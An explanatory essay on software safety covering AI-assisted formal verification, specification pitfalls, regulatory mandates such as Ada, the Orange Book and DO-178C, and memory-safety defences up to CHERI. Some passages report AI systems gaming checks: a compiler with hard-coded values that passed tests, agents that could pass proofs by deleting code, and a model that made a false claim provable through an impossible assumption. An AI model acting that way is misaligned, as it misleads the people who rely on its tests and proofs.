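Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He argued that although language models often write nonsense, this does little harm in a proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. He also expects AI to increase demand for verification, since people who no longer read their code will want some other assurance that it works.

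Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, makes a more urgent version of the argument in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. He cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but it contained hard-coded values that satisfied the tests and wouldn't work in general. A proof covers every input, so hard-coding the results for the test cases wouldn't be enough.

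De Moura also suggests an easier way to write some specifications. A person and an AI first write a slow, simple program that is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. De Moura has a stake in Lean's success, but this method would work in any proof assistant.

### Software that AI verified in 2026

The results so far largely support Kleppmann on the effort proofs require. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to verify one stage of a compiler. Human experts had spent several months on a proof of about 4,200 lines for a closely related stage. Using that proof as a template, the model wrote about 6,000 lines in 94.5 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided it and reviewed its work but wrote none of the proof. The model also found that part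 of the older method couldn't work for the new stage, and proved a counterexample.

The speed-up was smaller in a harder project. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the rules that prevent memory errors in Move, a language for financial contracts. Slides from Lean's developers report that he and Claude produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which makes the work about four or five times as fast. Sergey still had to supply the new ideas, and just the reasoning about calls between functions took two days.

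Formally verifying small programs can already be cheap. In Djinnlang, an experimental language, a person writes only the specification, and an AI writes both the program and the proof. *Djinnlang* (2026) reports on three examples, including a Sudoku solver and a data compressor. Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and cost $1,026, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost an estimated $47. For the basic Sudoku solver, GPT-6 Astra wrote 76 lines of code and 348 lines of proof from a 70-line specification. These problems are well defined, and the choice of model changed the cost about twentyfold, so the figures are a poor guide to what verifying a browser would cost.

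Zlib, a compression library used in many products, is closer to ordinary software. Kim Morrison, an engineer who works with de Moura, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little human help. The main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it doesn't establish that the compressed data are smaller or that other programs can read them. Morrison relied on zlib's existing tests for that, and the new version passed them.

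*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent ran more than 105 million tests against a copy of the verified program with the proofs removed. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's C++ runtime, which supports every Lean program, and a crash in an unverified part of the library. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern of bugs outside the verified code nine years earlier.

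The essay on cyber resilience had listed zlib among projects that would need a major, sustained effort, and had forecast that AI would most likely speed up verification by 3 to 10 times over the next few years. That forecast already looks too low for this kind of work, although writing a new implementation and proving a few key theorems about it is a smaller job than fully verifying the original C code.

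### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) describes the method. Many open-source projects already have fuzz harnesses, small programs that call a library with random data to see if it crashes. The researchers compile the library and its harness with extra checks, so that a memory error causes a crash. Software then turns the result into a theorem that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the repaired version. The researchers penalise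 changes to the library because an agent could otherwise "fix" a program by removing anything that might crash.

The work covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, which OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) compares with a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

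Nobody will ever read those proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would have considered this fatal, but it matters much less than whether the theorems are the right ones, because software checks the proofs.

### Specifications become the hard part

Lim and colleagues argue that many of these theorems cover too little. In their invented example, a library reads data in pieces, and its proof harness opens the data, reads once, and closes it. The proof succeeds because a single read never goes out of bounds. But suppose a program reads 40 bytes twice from data 64 bytes long. The library limits the second read to the total size of the data instead of the 24 bytes that remain, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. A user who saw the word "verified" would reasonably expect the proof to rule this out.

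The researchers propose harnesses that make every legal sequence of calls to a library, so that a proof covers any program that uses the library properly. AI agents work out the rules from the library's code and documentation, and people check the results. The researchers have released these harnesses for 29 libraries, but proofs for them are harder because a library's state carries over from one call to the next. The researchers specialise in fuzzing and are promoting their own method, but anyone can confirm the flaw in the example by hand.

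When an AI writes the specification as well as the proof, its errors can be harder to see. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a test in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false algebraic claim: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

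Tolmach and Klaus also cite a benchmark in which AI models wrote formal descriptions of existing systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a reason to emphasise the need for experts, but their examples are specific enough to be convincing.

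Kleppmann expected this problem and answers that writing a specification is still far easier than writing a proof by hand. That is true for compression or sorting. For a browser, people would first have to agree on what it should do in every situation, and making proofs easier doesn't help them agree. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right to worry about specifications, and their emphasis on readers applies here too, because someone has to read a specification to judge whether it matches what people want.

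### Tools, rival provers and adoption

AI has also done less about missing tools. Concurrent software, which does several things at once, is especially hard to verify. According to the essay on cyber resilience, this is why the version of seL4 for several processor cores remains unverified. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover only programs that do one thing at a time. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks for AI provers leave out concurrency and detailed reasoning about shared memory, so high scores can make the provers look more capable than they are.

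Existing tools may also slow down badly on large programs. Lean's developers found that their standard framework's running time grew faster than program length, so they had to build a new one for projects such as a planned verification of the Signal messaging protocol.

Another obstacle is what Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls "Formal Babel". Researchers have written dozens of incompatible mathematical definitions of C, and a proof based on one can't easily support a proof based on another. AI may help. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a translation of 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean, with proofs that the translations are faithful. AI models completed 97% of them alone. People spent about two days on six difficult ones, and Theorem estimates that doing the whole job by hand would have taken almost three years. However, a textbook is much tidier than the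 competing definitions of C.

The checkers can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind of flaw that can let a checker accept a false proof. Lean's developers encourage others to write independent checkers, because when two checkers disagree, at least one has made a mistake. Independent checkers matter more now that AI systems generate millions of lines of proof and are rewarded when their proofs are accepted.

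Adoption may change most slowly. The 123 libraries were compiled for RISC-V processors, while most people run them on x86 or ARM machines with a different version of the standard C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for a complete x86 program after about six weeks of work. The standard C library made even a simple program complicated, because the library executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before the program proper begins. The proof also assumes one particular model of processor.

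Maintainers must then accept the repaired code and keep its proof up to date, although most of the benefit goes to other people. AI can redo a proof after each change, which weakens the 1979 objection that programs change too quickly for proofs to keep up, but someone still has to pay for that work.

A company can adopt verification more easily when it controls its own product. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates the code into Lean for verification. Microsoft's engineers write ordinary Rust, including new optimisations for particular processors, and adapt the proofs as the code changes. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," says Son Ho, who works on the project. Microsoft can deliver the verified code in a routine update without customers needing to know about the proof.

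## What happened where law, procurement or certification demanded the safer design?

Microsoft can decide to verify its own library, but governments and regulators have tried to impose safety requirements on whole industries by refusing to buy or approve products that don't meet them. This should help if safer designs lose because buyers can't tell which products are safer, or because the failures harm other people. A plausible guess is that a requirement works when buyers can't go elsewhere, someone can check compliance, and waivers are rare.

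### Ada and its waivers

By a widely cited estimate, the US Defense Department's software in the 1970s used at least 450 programming languages and dialects. Often only the company that wrote a system could maintain it. The Department therefore commissioned a single language, Ada, which became a standard in 1983.

Ada was meant mainly to save money, but it also prevented many errors. It checks array bounds, and a programmer can declare feet and metres as different types so that the compiler rejects any line that adds one to the other.

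The US Department of Defense required Ada for new mission-critical software in 1983 and for most of its other software in 1987. To use another language, a project needed a waiver from a senior official, had to choose from an approved list, and had to show that its choice would cost less over the system's life.

The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a study the Department had requested, found that officials had granted only 31 waivers from the Ada requirement since 1992. But by 1994, just 33% of the mission-critical code in ordinary high-level languages was in Ada, while 25% was in C or C++, even though C had never been on the approved list. Some of this code was probably older than the rule, but the Council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process. According to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996), no Pentagon official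 had cracked down on them.

Officials granted most requests they received, but many managers never asked because they feared a request would reflect badly on them. Some of these managers used Ada where it was a poor choice.

### What Ada did for defects and cost

The best evidence for Ada came from a company that had written compilers and other tools in both C and Ada, totaling more than a million lines. Stephen Zeigler, who worked there, found 0.68 defects per 1,000 lines of C and 0.10 per 1,000 lines of Ada, at a cost of $10.50 and $6.60 per line respectively. Ada needed about 16% more lines for the same feature. After correcting for this, the National Research Council calculated that C had 5.9 times as many defects per feature and cost 1.37 times as much. But the company sold Ada tools, and Zeigler's programmers were unusually experienced.

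A NASA laboratory that wrote flight-dynamics software showed how hard it is to isolate the effect of a programming language. Its engineers first found that Ada projects cost less than Fortran ones because they reused more code. When they organised Fortran code for reuse in the same way, they made similar savings. Ada code still had less than half the defect rate of Fortran code, and a later study still put Ada's development costs 40% lower. Boeing, which used Ada for about 70% of the new code on its 777 airliner, found no correlation between a system's language and its number of problems.

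The Council judged that Ada reduced defects but that the evidence on cost was too weak to be conclusive. Its committee included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products. The Council also reported that Zeigler and the NASA laboratory thought other factors, such as testing and design, mattered more than the language.

### Why the requirement ended

Few companies outside defence and aerospace adopted Ada. Early compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive, and by 1996 only 6 of the 53 leading computer science programmes in the United States taught the language. Vendors of database and graphics software usually released a C interface first, and an Ada version could arrive months or years later and often cost more. The Defense Department had been one of the largest buyers of software when it commissioned Ada, but commercial demand had since far outgrown its own, so increasing returns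 favoured C even inside the Department.

The National Research Council recommended keeping the Ada requirement for weapons and other "warfighting" software, which had few commercial equivalents, and dropping it elsewhere. It also told the Defense Department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and training or drop the requirement entirely. At the time, the Department was planning to cut its yearly support from $10 million to almost nothing.

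In April 1997 Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible for the policy, ended the Ada requirement for all software (Paige, 1997, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*). Projects still had to consider Ada but no longer needed a waiver to reject it.

Some of Ada's supporters welcomed the change. Jerry Rudisin at Rational Software, an Ada supplier, thought many engineers disliked the language because they had to use it, according to John Keller, a journalist who covered military electronics. Ada is still used in a niche that includes aircraft, railways and air traffic control, but it lost ground even there. The F-22 fighter relied heavily on Ada, but Lockheed Martin chose mainly C++ for the later F-35, with a long list of rules about which features programmers could use.

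### The Orange Book

The Defense Department also tried to create a market for secure operating systems. In 1983 a new centre within the National Security Agency published evaluation criteria that people called the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. Companies submitted products, and government evaluators assigned each one a class:

| Class | Main addition at this class | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
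|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can protect their files from each other | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of each user's actions, and no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels, with rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules and a more structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A small security core that checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification that the design follows the security model | 4 |

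Class D was for products that met none of these standards. The counts come from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) and include new versions of the same product. The Orange Book's creators had expected companies to start at C2, move up to B1, and then compete to build systems in the top three classes, but only 15 of the 76 evaluations were in those classes.

Steven Lipner managed one of the most ambitious attempts to earn a class A1 security rating, a security kernel for VAX computers that Digital Equipment began planning in 1981. The kernel ran ordinary copies of Digital's operating systems in separate virtual machines, so customers could keep their existing programs. By late 1989 it was working at outside test sites and its developers were confident that it could earn the A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990.

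Lipner, who made that decision, says the market was too small. After nine years, the kernel ran on ageing hardware and didn't support Ethernet. It was designed for many people sharing one computer, while customers were moving to their own workstations. Export controls would have made it hard to sell even to close allies. Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough customers, but Digital would have had to pay for several more years of work to find out.

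Other companies had similar experiences. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of SCOMP, the first system to reach A1. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3. For a government secure mail system, the formal work for A1 added about 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software. These figures come from different products, but they help explain why companies stopped aiming for A1.

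The government had promised a market for secure systems but had not made its agencies buy them. An agency could ask for strong security and then relax the requirement when an ordinary system was cheaper and more modern. Evaluation made this worse because it could take years, and by then the approved version was out of date.

Evaluators and companies also disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of C2, but RACF received only C1 in 1984, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. Companies hired people to write design documents that satisfied evaluators but that their own developers didn't use.

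The higher classes may also have required the wrong product, since commercial customers had little use for military secrecy labels. In a Navy experiment with email, a system that enforced the label rules was almost unusable. Karger (2002) points out that Multics, an early time-sharing system that reached B2, was the only security-enhanced system whose protections were part of the standard product for every customer. He credits this for how well the protections worked with applications. The other systems were special editions, which software makers had less reason to support.

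In 1987 the government tried a more modest policy, "C2 by '92", which told agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. This time most large suppliers complied, and an agency would soon have found it hard to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 evaluation. But the policy's effect was smaller than this suggests, with 12 C2 evaluations in the seven years to 1990 and only 20 in the next eight.

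C2 also required features that suppliers could add to an existing system, such as access lists and activity logs. These features are common today, though suppliers might have added them without the requirement. A rating could cover much less than buyers assumed. In 1996, Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive.

By the late 1990s, outside researchers were finding flaws in evaluated products as easily as in unevaluated ones. Lipner concludes that the scheme probably did more harm than good, because the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. In 2014 its American successor decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls the approach of setting security standards and testing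 against them "at best a partial success".

### Software that has to fly

An airline can't buy an uncertified airliner just because it is cheaper. Regulators must approve each design, and makers of aircraft software normally satisfy them by following DO-178C, a document that sorts software by how much harm a failure could do. The most critical software needs the most evidence. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

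They must also show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, explains that the most critical software needs "modified condition/decision coverage". Here is an invented rule for the panels on a wing that slow an aircraft after landing:

```
if (on_ground && (wheels_turning || pilot_override))
    raise_panels();
```

The three conditions have eight possible combinations. The standard requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four are enough:

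| On the ground | Wheels turning | Pilot override | Panels rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The top two rows differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so they show that this condition affects the result. Other pairs show the same for the wheels and the override. If a programmer forgot the override, the last test would fail.

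DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets companies replace some tests with formal proofs. They must justify the method and still test the program on its real hardware. Airbus had already used proofs instead of some tests of individual functions for the A380. Unlike most software companies, an aircraft manufacturer has a reason to pay for proofs, because they can replace work it would otherwise have to do.

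DO-178C doesn't specify a programming language, and much aircraft software is in C. Developers make C safer by avoiding some of its features. Goodloe notes that the usual guidelines forbid recursion (a function calling itself) and requesting memory while the program runs. Forbidding those requests also prevents use-after-free bugs. Array overruns remain possible, but tools can rule them out. One such tool, Astrée, proved that Airbus flight-control software written in C had none.

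These restrictions suit a flight computer, which repeats much the same calculations many times a second, but they would be impractical in a browser, where the memory a page will need can't be known in advance. Certification also helps keep C in use, because a company that changes language needs new tools, new evidence and often new approval. Okhravi and colleagues list certification among the reasons old C code is so hard to replace.

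Civil aviation has an excellent safety record, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to DO-178C, because pilots, maintenance and backup systems also prevent accidents. The standard is better at showing that software meets its requirements than at showing that the requirements are safe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The code largely worked as specified. Boeing employees had also done much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf, which weakened the check on those design decisions.

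Certification relies on requirements, which makes machine learning hard to certify. Goodloe gives the example of software that identifies birds from a large set of pictures, and asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. Engineers can easily find tests that activate every unit in a neural network, but these tests give little evidence of whether it will recognise the next bird. He thinks certification is more practical for tasks such as avoiding collisions, where engineers can already state what the system should do.

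### Messages that run to a timetable

Certification also affects how an aircraft's computers communicate. Cars and aircraft contain many small computers, called controllers, that share a set of wires called a bus. If two controllers send at once, their messages can interfere, so every bus needs a way to determine which controller sends when.

In an event-triggered system, a controller sends a message when something happens. The best-known example is CAN, which Bosch introduced for cars in the 1980s. Each message starts with a number, and urgent messages get low numbers. If several controllers start sending at once, the one whose message has the lowest number continues while the others wait.

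In a time-triggered system, every controller has a synchronised clock and a copy of the same timetable, and sends messages only in its own slots. Hermann Kopetz and colleagues at the Technical University of Vienna developed a leading version, the Time-Triggered Protocol (TTP).

Suppose four controllers share a bus and each message takes one millisecond. With a timetable, each controller gets a slot every four milliseconds, so a reading that just misses its slot waits nearly four milliseconds, however busy the other controllers are. On CAN, a reading goes out immediately if the bus is free, and the most urgent message waits at most one millisecond while the message already on the wire finishes. But if a faulty controller keeps sending urgent messages, the least urgent message may never get through.

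TTP prevents this with a guardian, a circuit that connects a controller to the bus only during its slot. The timetable also lets controllers detect within one round when another fails to transmit in its slot, whereas silence on CAN may just mean that nothing has happened.

However, engineers must agree on the timetable in advance, and adding a controller may mean changing it. This is a serious inconvenience for carmakers, who buy parts from many suppliers and sell many versions of each model. Slots go unused when there is nothing to report. CAN chips were also cheap and already in mass production.

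Time-triggered buses did best in aircraft. Honeywell used one inside the main computers of the Boeing 777, and TTP controls cabin pressure on the Airbus A380 and connects parts of the electrical and air systems on the Boeing 787. No regulator demanded TTP by name, but manufacturers had to show that critical messages would arrive in time even after a failure, which is easier when messages are sent on a timetable. Certification alone can't explain why these buses did better in aircraft than in cars, because aircraft makers build far fewer machines and the price of a chip matters less to them.

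Even aircraft makers often chose a compromise. The main data networks of the A380 and 787 are based on Ethernet, the standard for office networks. They limit how often each sender may transmit instead of giving it a fixed time slot. This limit is enough for engineers to calculate the longest possible delay, and the design let the manufacturers use more existing technology.

BMW, DaimlerChrysler and several chip makers backed FlexRay, a car network that divided each communication cycle into fixed time slots and a period for event-triggered messages. It entered production in 2006. Its backers had expected carmakers to replace the mechanical and hydraulic links to brakes and steering with wires, which would have made guaranteed timing essential, but most carmakers kept those links as a backup. CAN then got a faster version, Ethernet offered much more capacity than FlexRay, and FlexRay remained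 a niche technology.

Kopetz's main idea has since become part of Ethernet, through a family of standards called Time-Sensitive Networking that adds synchronised clocks and timetables. Engineers can schedule critical messages and leave the remaining time for ordinary traffic, so they no longer need a separate network to get predictable timing.

### When requirements work

The bus designs competed without a direct mandate, so the best test of the hypothesis comes from the cases in which an authority set a rule:

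| Requirement | Could buyers go elsewhere? | Did anyone check? | Exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes, to C and commercial products | Rarely | Few official, many unofficial | Ada survived in a niche |
| Orange Book, B2 and above | Yes, to ordinary systems | Yes, slowly | Common | Almost no market |
| Orange Book, C2 | Not easily | Yes | Rarely needed | Existing systems added features |
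| DO-178C | No | Yes | Rare | Manufacturers complied, often in C |

The hypothesis predicts compliance fairly well, but four cases are too few to separate the effects of its three conditions. The number of waivers is also a poor measure of compliance. The Ada requirement had very few waivers but failed because projects could ignore it without requesting one. The share of new projects that follow a rule would be a much better measure.

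Compliance didn't displace the dominant design in any of these cases. C2 and DO-178C succeeded partly because companies could meet them by changing what they already had. Switching to a different language or a new kind of operating system cost much more, and the authorities that required it didn't buy enough to cover that cost for the whole industry. Market size should therefore be a fourth condition in the hypothesis. The National Research Council made a similar distinction when it supported Ada only for weapons software, where the Defense Department was still the main customer.

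### Current pressure for memory safety

Governments are now pressing for memory-safe languages, so far mostly with advice. Okhravi and colleagues cite a 2024 White House report that encouraged companies to adopt them, and 2025 guidance from the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on how to do it. CISA has also asked manufacturers to publish roadmaps for dealing with memory safety in their existing products. Private companies can ignore all of this without penalty. Britain's government has instead helped pay for the development of CHERI processors.

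Some large companies are doing what the guidance recommends, but mostly not because of it. Google's move to safe languages on Android, for example, was already well under way by 2024. The guidance may matter more at companies that have done nothing, because engineers can cite it to their managers and customers can ask about it. It could become much stronger if agencies made a credible roadmap a condition of purchase, although Ada's history suggests that they would also have to reject suppliers who didn't have one.

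The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding security requirements for most products with software or a network connection sold in the EU, a market that few large manufacturers can afford to leave. Manufacturers must assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates. Most of these duties apply from December 2027. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

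The Act doesn't require a memory-safe language, and manufacturers can assess most ordinary products themselves. A company can therefore comply by testing its C code more thoroughly and fixing flaws faster. But the Act moves some of the cost of insecure software from users to manufacturers, a change that Anderson's account of cash-machine fraud supports. That should make Rust more attractive for new code, where it can prevent years of repairs, but it should do much less to change old code. If regulators rarely inspect products or impose fines, even the effect on new code could be small.

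## How well has adding safety to an existing design worked?

Software companies have been adding protections to their existing C and C++ code since the late 1990s. Attackers have found a way past each new defence, but attacks have become harder. A few retrofits, such as encrypting web traffic, have nearly ruled out a whole class of failure.

### From canaries to checked libraries

When a C program calls a function, it stores a return address, which marks where to resume afterwards. This address is in the same stretch of memory as the function's local variables, so an overrun can replace it and make the processor run code the attacker chooses. A stack canary is a value stored between the variables and the return address. The program checks it before the function returns, and a changed value reveals an overrun. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer et al., 2013) reports that canaries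 slow programs by less than 1%. Attackers turned to bugs that let them choose where to write, so they could skip the canary, and to overwriting other stored code addresses that canaries don't protect.

Attackers also used to place their own instructions in a program's data and jump to them. Once processors could refuse to run data as code, attackers began chaining together short pieces of code already in the program. They need to know where those pieces are, and randomising the memory layout hides those addresses with almost no slowdown. But this works only while the layout stays secret, and a bug that lets an attacker write to memory can often help them read memory too.

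In a browser, for example, a malicious page could overwrite the stored length of a piece of text, read far past its end, and find an address there. Randomisation usually moves a library as one block, so a single address from it reveals where the rest is. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that used leaked addresses to get past both defences. Five of them used scripts running on the victim's machine.

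Control-flow integrity checks a stored code address just before the program uses it, in case an attacker has changed it. The compiler lists the legitimate targets of each jump, and the program halts if the address isn't on the list. The original version slowed programs by about 16% on average and 45% at worst. Precise lists require analyzing the whole program, which is difficult when it loads separately compiled libraries, so practical versions often allow a jump to any function that the program could call indirectly.

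Attackers can look for a useful function on that long list, or leave code addresses alone and change only data. This defence doesn't detect attacks of the second kind, such as overwriting `is_admin` in the first section's example.

When Google released Chrome in 2008, the browser ran the code that interprets web pages inside a sandbox. Attackers who exploited a bug in that code usually needed a second bug to escape, either in the kernel or in the part of the browser with full rights. They learned to find both kinds, and contestants at hacking competitions in 2012 broke into Chrome four times. In 2018 Google began giving each website its own process, which used at least 10% more memory.

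Sandboxed code must still request files or network access from a more trusted part of the program, and those requests can cause that part to misuse its privileges, which is known as the confused deputy problem. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (2024) urges researchers to pay more attention to this danger.

Checked libraries add the missing bounds check to functions that programmers already call. C's `strcpy` copies all of a text even if the destination is too small. A replacement, `strlcpy`, takes the destination's size and stops copying at that limit, but programmers have to change every call and can still give the wrong size. In C++, a company can instead switch on bounds checks inside the standard library and recompile. Google did this across its server software and reported in 2024 that the checks slowed the software by about 0.3% and exposed more than 1,000 bugs.

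The checks are very effective for the little effort they take. They stop overruns in accesses that go through the library, but not in plain C arrays such as `ids`, and they do little to stop a program from using memory after freeing it, so attackers can concentrate on those bugs.

### Memory tagging

Memory tagging can catch both kinds of bug. In Arm's version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), the memory allocator gives each block one of 16 tags and puts the same tag in unused bits of the pointer to it. The processor compares the two when the program uses the pointer, and a mismatch stops the program. This catches an overrun into the next block if neighbouring blocks have different tags. When the allocator reuses a freed block, it changes the tag, so old pointers usually stop working.

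An attacker who has to guess a tag succeeds about one time in 16. If the attacker tried this once on each of 1,000 phones, it would work on about 62 and crash a program on the rest, which would probably attract attention. An attacker who can learn the tag doesn't have to guess. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, researchers have shown that Google's Pixel phones reveal tags through small differences in timing.

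Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement in September 2025, after five years of work. On the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, it is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. It combines an improved form of Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) with allocators that keep different types of data apart and several measures to keep the tags secret. The phone checks each tag at the moment of access. Apple rejected MTE's delayed-reporting mode because the delay gives attackers time to act.

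Apple's attack team tried to rebuild exploits that spyware makers had used against iPhones, and failed even with new bugs. Apple says the system uses chip area and memory and slows the processor, but doesn't say by how much. It also acknowledges that the system can miss an overflow within a single block of memory, because the whole block has one tag. If `ids` and `is_admin` were in the same record, the bad write would go through.

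In May 2026, Calif, a small security company, announced an exploit that worked despite this protection on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. One of its researchers found the bugs on April 25, and the team had a working exploit by May 1. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped with both steps. The exploit changes only data and gives an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Calif withheld the technical details so that Apple could fix the flaws first. The exploit works only if the attacker can already run a program on the Mac, which is a much easier starting point than a spyware maker usually has on someone else's iPhone. It therefore doesn't contradict Apple's tests, but it suggests that AI makes it easier to find the few bugs that such a defence leaves exploitable. Apple fixed 273 flaws of all kinds in September 2026, and Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September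 2026* (2026) connects that number to AI-assisted bug finding.

### How much slowdown will people accept?

Szekeres and colleagues compared the protections available in 2013 and found that those with an overhead above roughly 10% rarely came into wide use. The deployed protections added almost no overhead on average. The fastest software implementation of complete memory safety for C that they found more than doubled a program's running time.

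The slower defences also tended to break old libraries. A "shadow stack", which keeps a second copy of return addresses, slowed programs by only 5% and still hadn't come into wide use.

Linux distributions' adoption of full randomisation is better evidence. Full randomisation moves the main part of a program as well as its libraries, which requires the compiler to produce code that works at any address. On 32-bit PCs such code ran about 10% slower on average, and most distributions left the option off. The slowdown is much smaller on 64-bit processors, and Ubuntu switched the option on by default for them in 2016. The protection was essentially the same in both cases, so distributions had probably left it off because of the slowdown.

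Engineers might combine several low-overhead defences, since each stops only some attacks. Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala (2026), in *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation*, tested such combinations on small C programs and compared them with Rust and Go. They paired Checked C, an extension of C with bounds checks, with experimental allocators that prevent use-after-free attacks.

In principle, this pairing covers five of the six kinds of flaw the researchers considered. The sixth, reading a variable before giving it a value, accounts for only 19 of the 12,306 vulnerabilities they counted. In practice, the combination was fragile. After a tool added Checked C's annotations to 33 C programs, 14 failed to compile. Adding a sanitizer that uses memory tags made Checked C programs crash as soon as they requested memory.

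Laramore and colleagues also report that protected C programs took 1.5 to 4.5 times as long as Rust ones. This gap probably overstates how much the protection slows C programs, because different volunteers wrote the C and Rust versions, and some combinations of protections included debugging tools that few companies would ship. In one test, the C program took 1.93 seconds without protection, 1.86 with a safer allocator, and 3.99 only when a debugging tool was added as well.

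Protections can also undermine each other. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, describe what can happen when a team rewrites part of a C program in Rust. The C code may have control-flow integrity, which checks code addresses before the program uses them. The Rust code doesn't make this check, because safe Rust can't corrupt those addresses. But a memory bug in the remaining C code can still overwrite an address that the Rust code uses, which allows the attack that both protections were meant to stop.

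### CHERI puts limits in every pointer

CHERI, developed by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces each 64-bit pointer with a 128-bit one called a capability. A capability holds an address, the limits of the memory it can reach, and what the program may do there. A hidden extra bit protects it from forgery, much like the tags in IBM's System/38. A program can narrow a capability's limits but can't widen them.

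In the three-line example, the capability for `ids` covers 12 bytes, so the write to position 3 always stops the program. CHERI has no secret for an attacker to guess or steal. By default it doesn't separate the fields of a single record, though a stricter setting does.

A CHERI capability carries its own limits, so the processor can check them without the table lookups that the Intel 432 needed. CHERI is also a compatible replacement, at least for software, because existing programs can run unchanged alongside protected ones, although they don't get the protection themselves.

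To protect a C program, developers recompile it and fix whatever breaks. If the program stores a pointer in a 64-bit integer, for instance, the pointer loses its limits and its valid bit. *Digital Security by Design (DSbD) programme outcomes*, from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, reports that developers had to change from less than 0.1% to 2% of lines. In a system as long as Linux, which has 40 million lines, that would mean changing from fewer than 40,000 to 800,000 lines.

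These figures are based on a lot of experience. Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, estimate that more than 70 organisations had together adapted over 100 million lines of open-source code, including the FreeBSD kernel and a complete desktop.

UKRI's summary claims that CHERI could have prevented 100% of known memory-safety vulnerabilities, but its detailed figures range from 70% to 100%, depending on the software. Slides by Arm's Grisenthwaite (2022) put the share at two-thirds.

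### What CHERI costs in speed

Arm built Morello, a prototype CHERI processor, by modifying an existing design in twelve months. Researchers then ran a standard set of programs on several versions of it:

| Version | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Standard CHERI code, original design | 28% |
| Code adjusted to avoid a weakness in Morello, with reduced protection | 15% |
| The same adjusted code, improved design | 6% |
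| Estimate for a future optimised chip | 2–3% |

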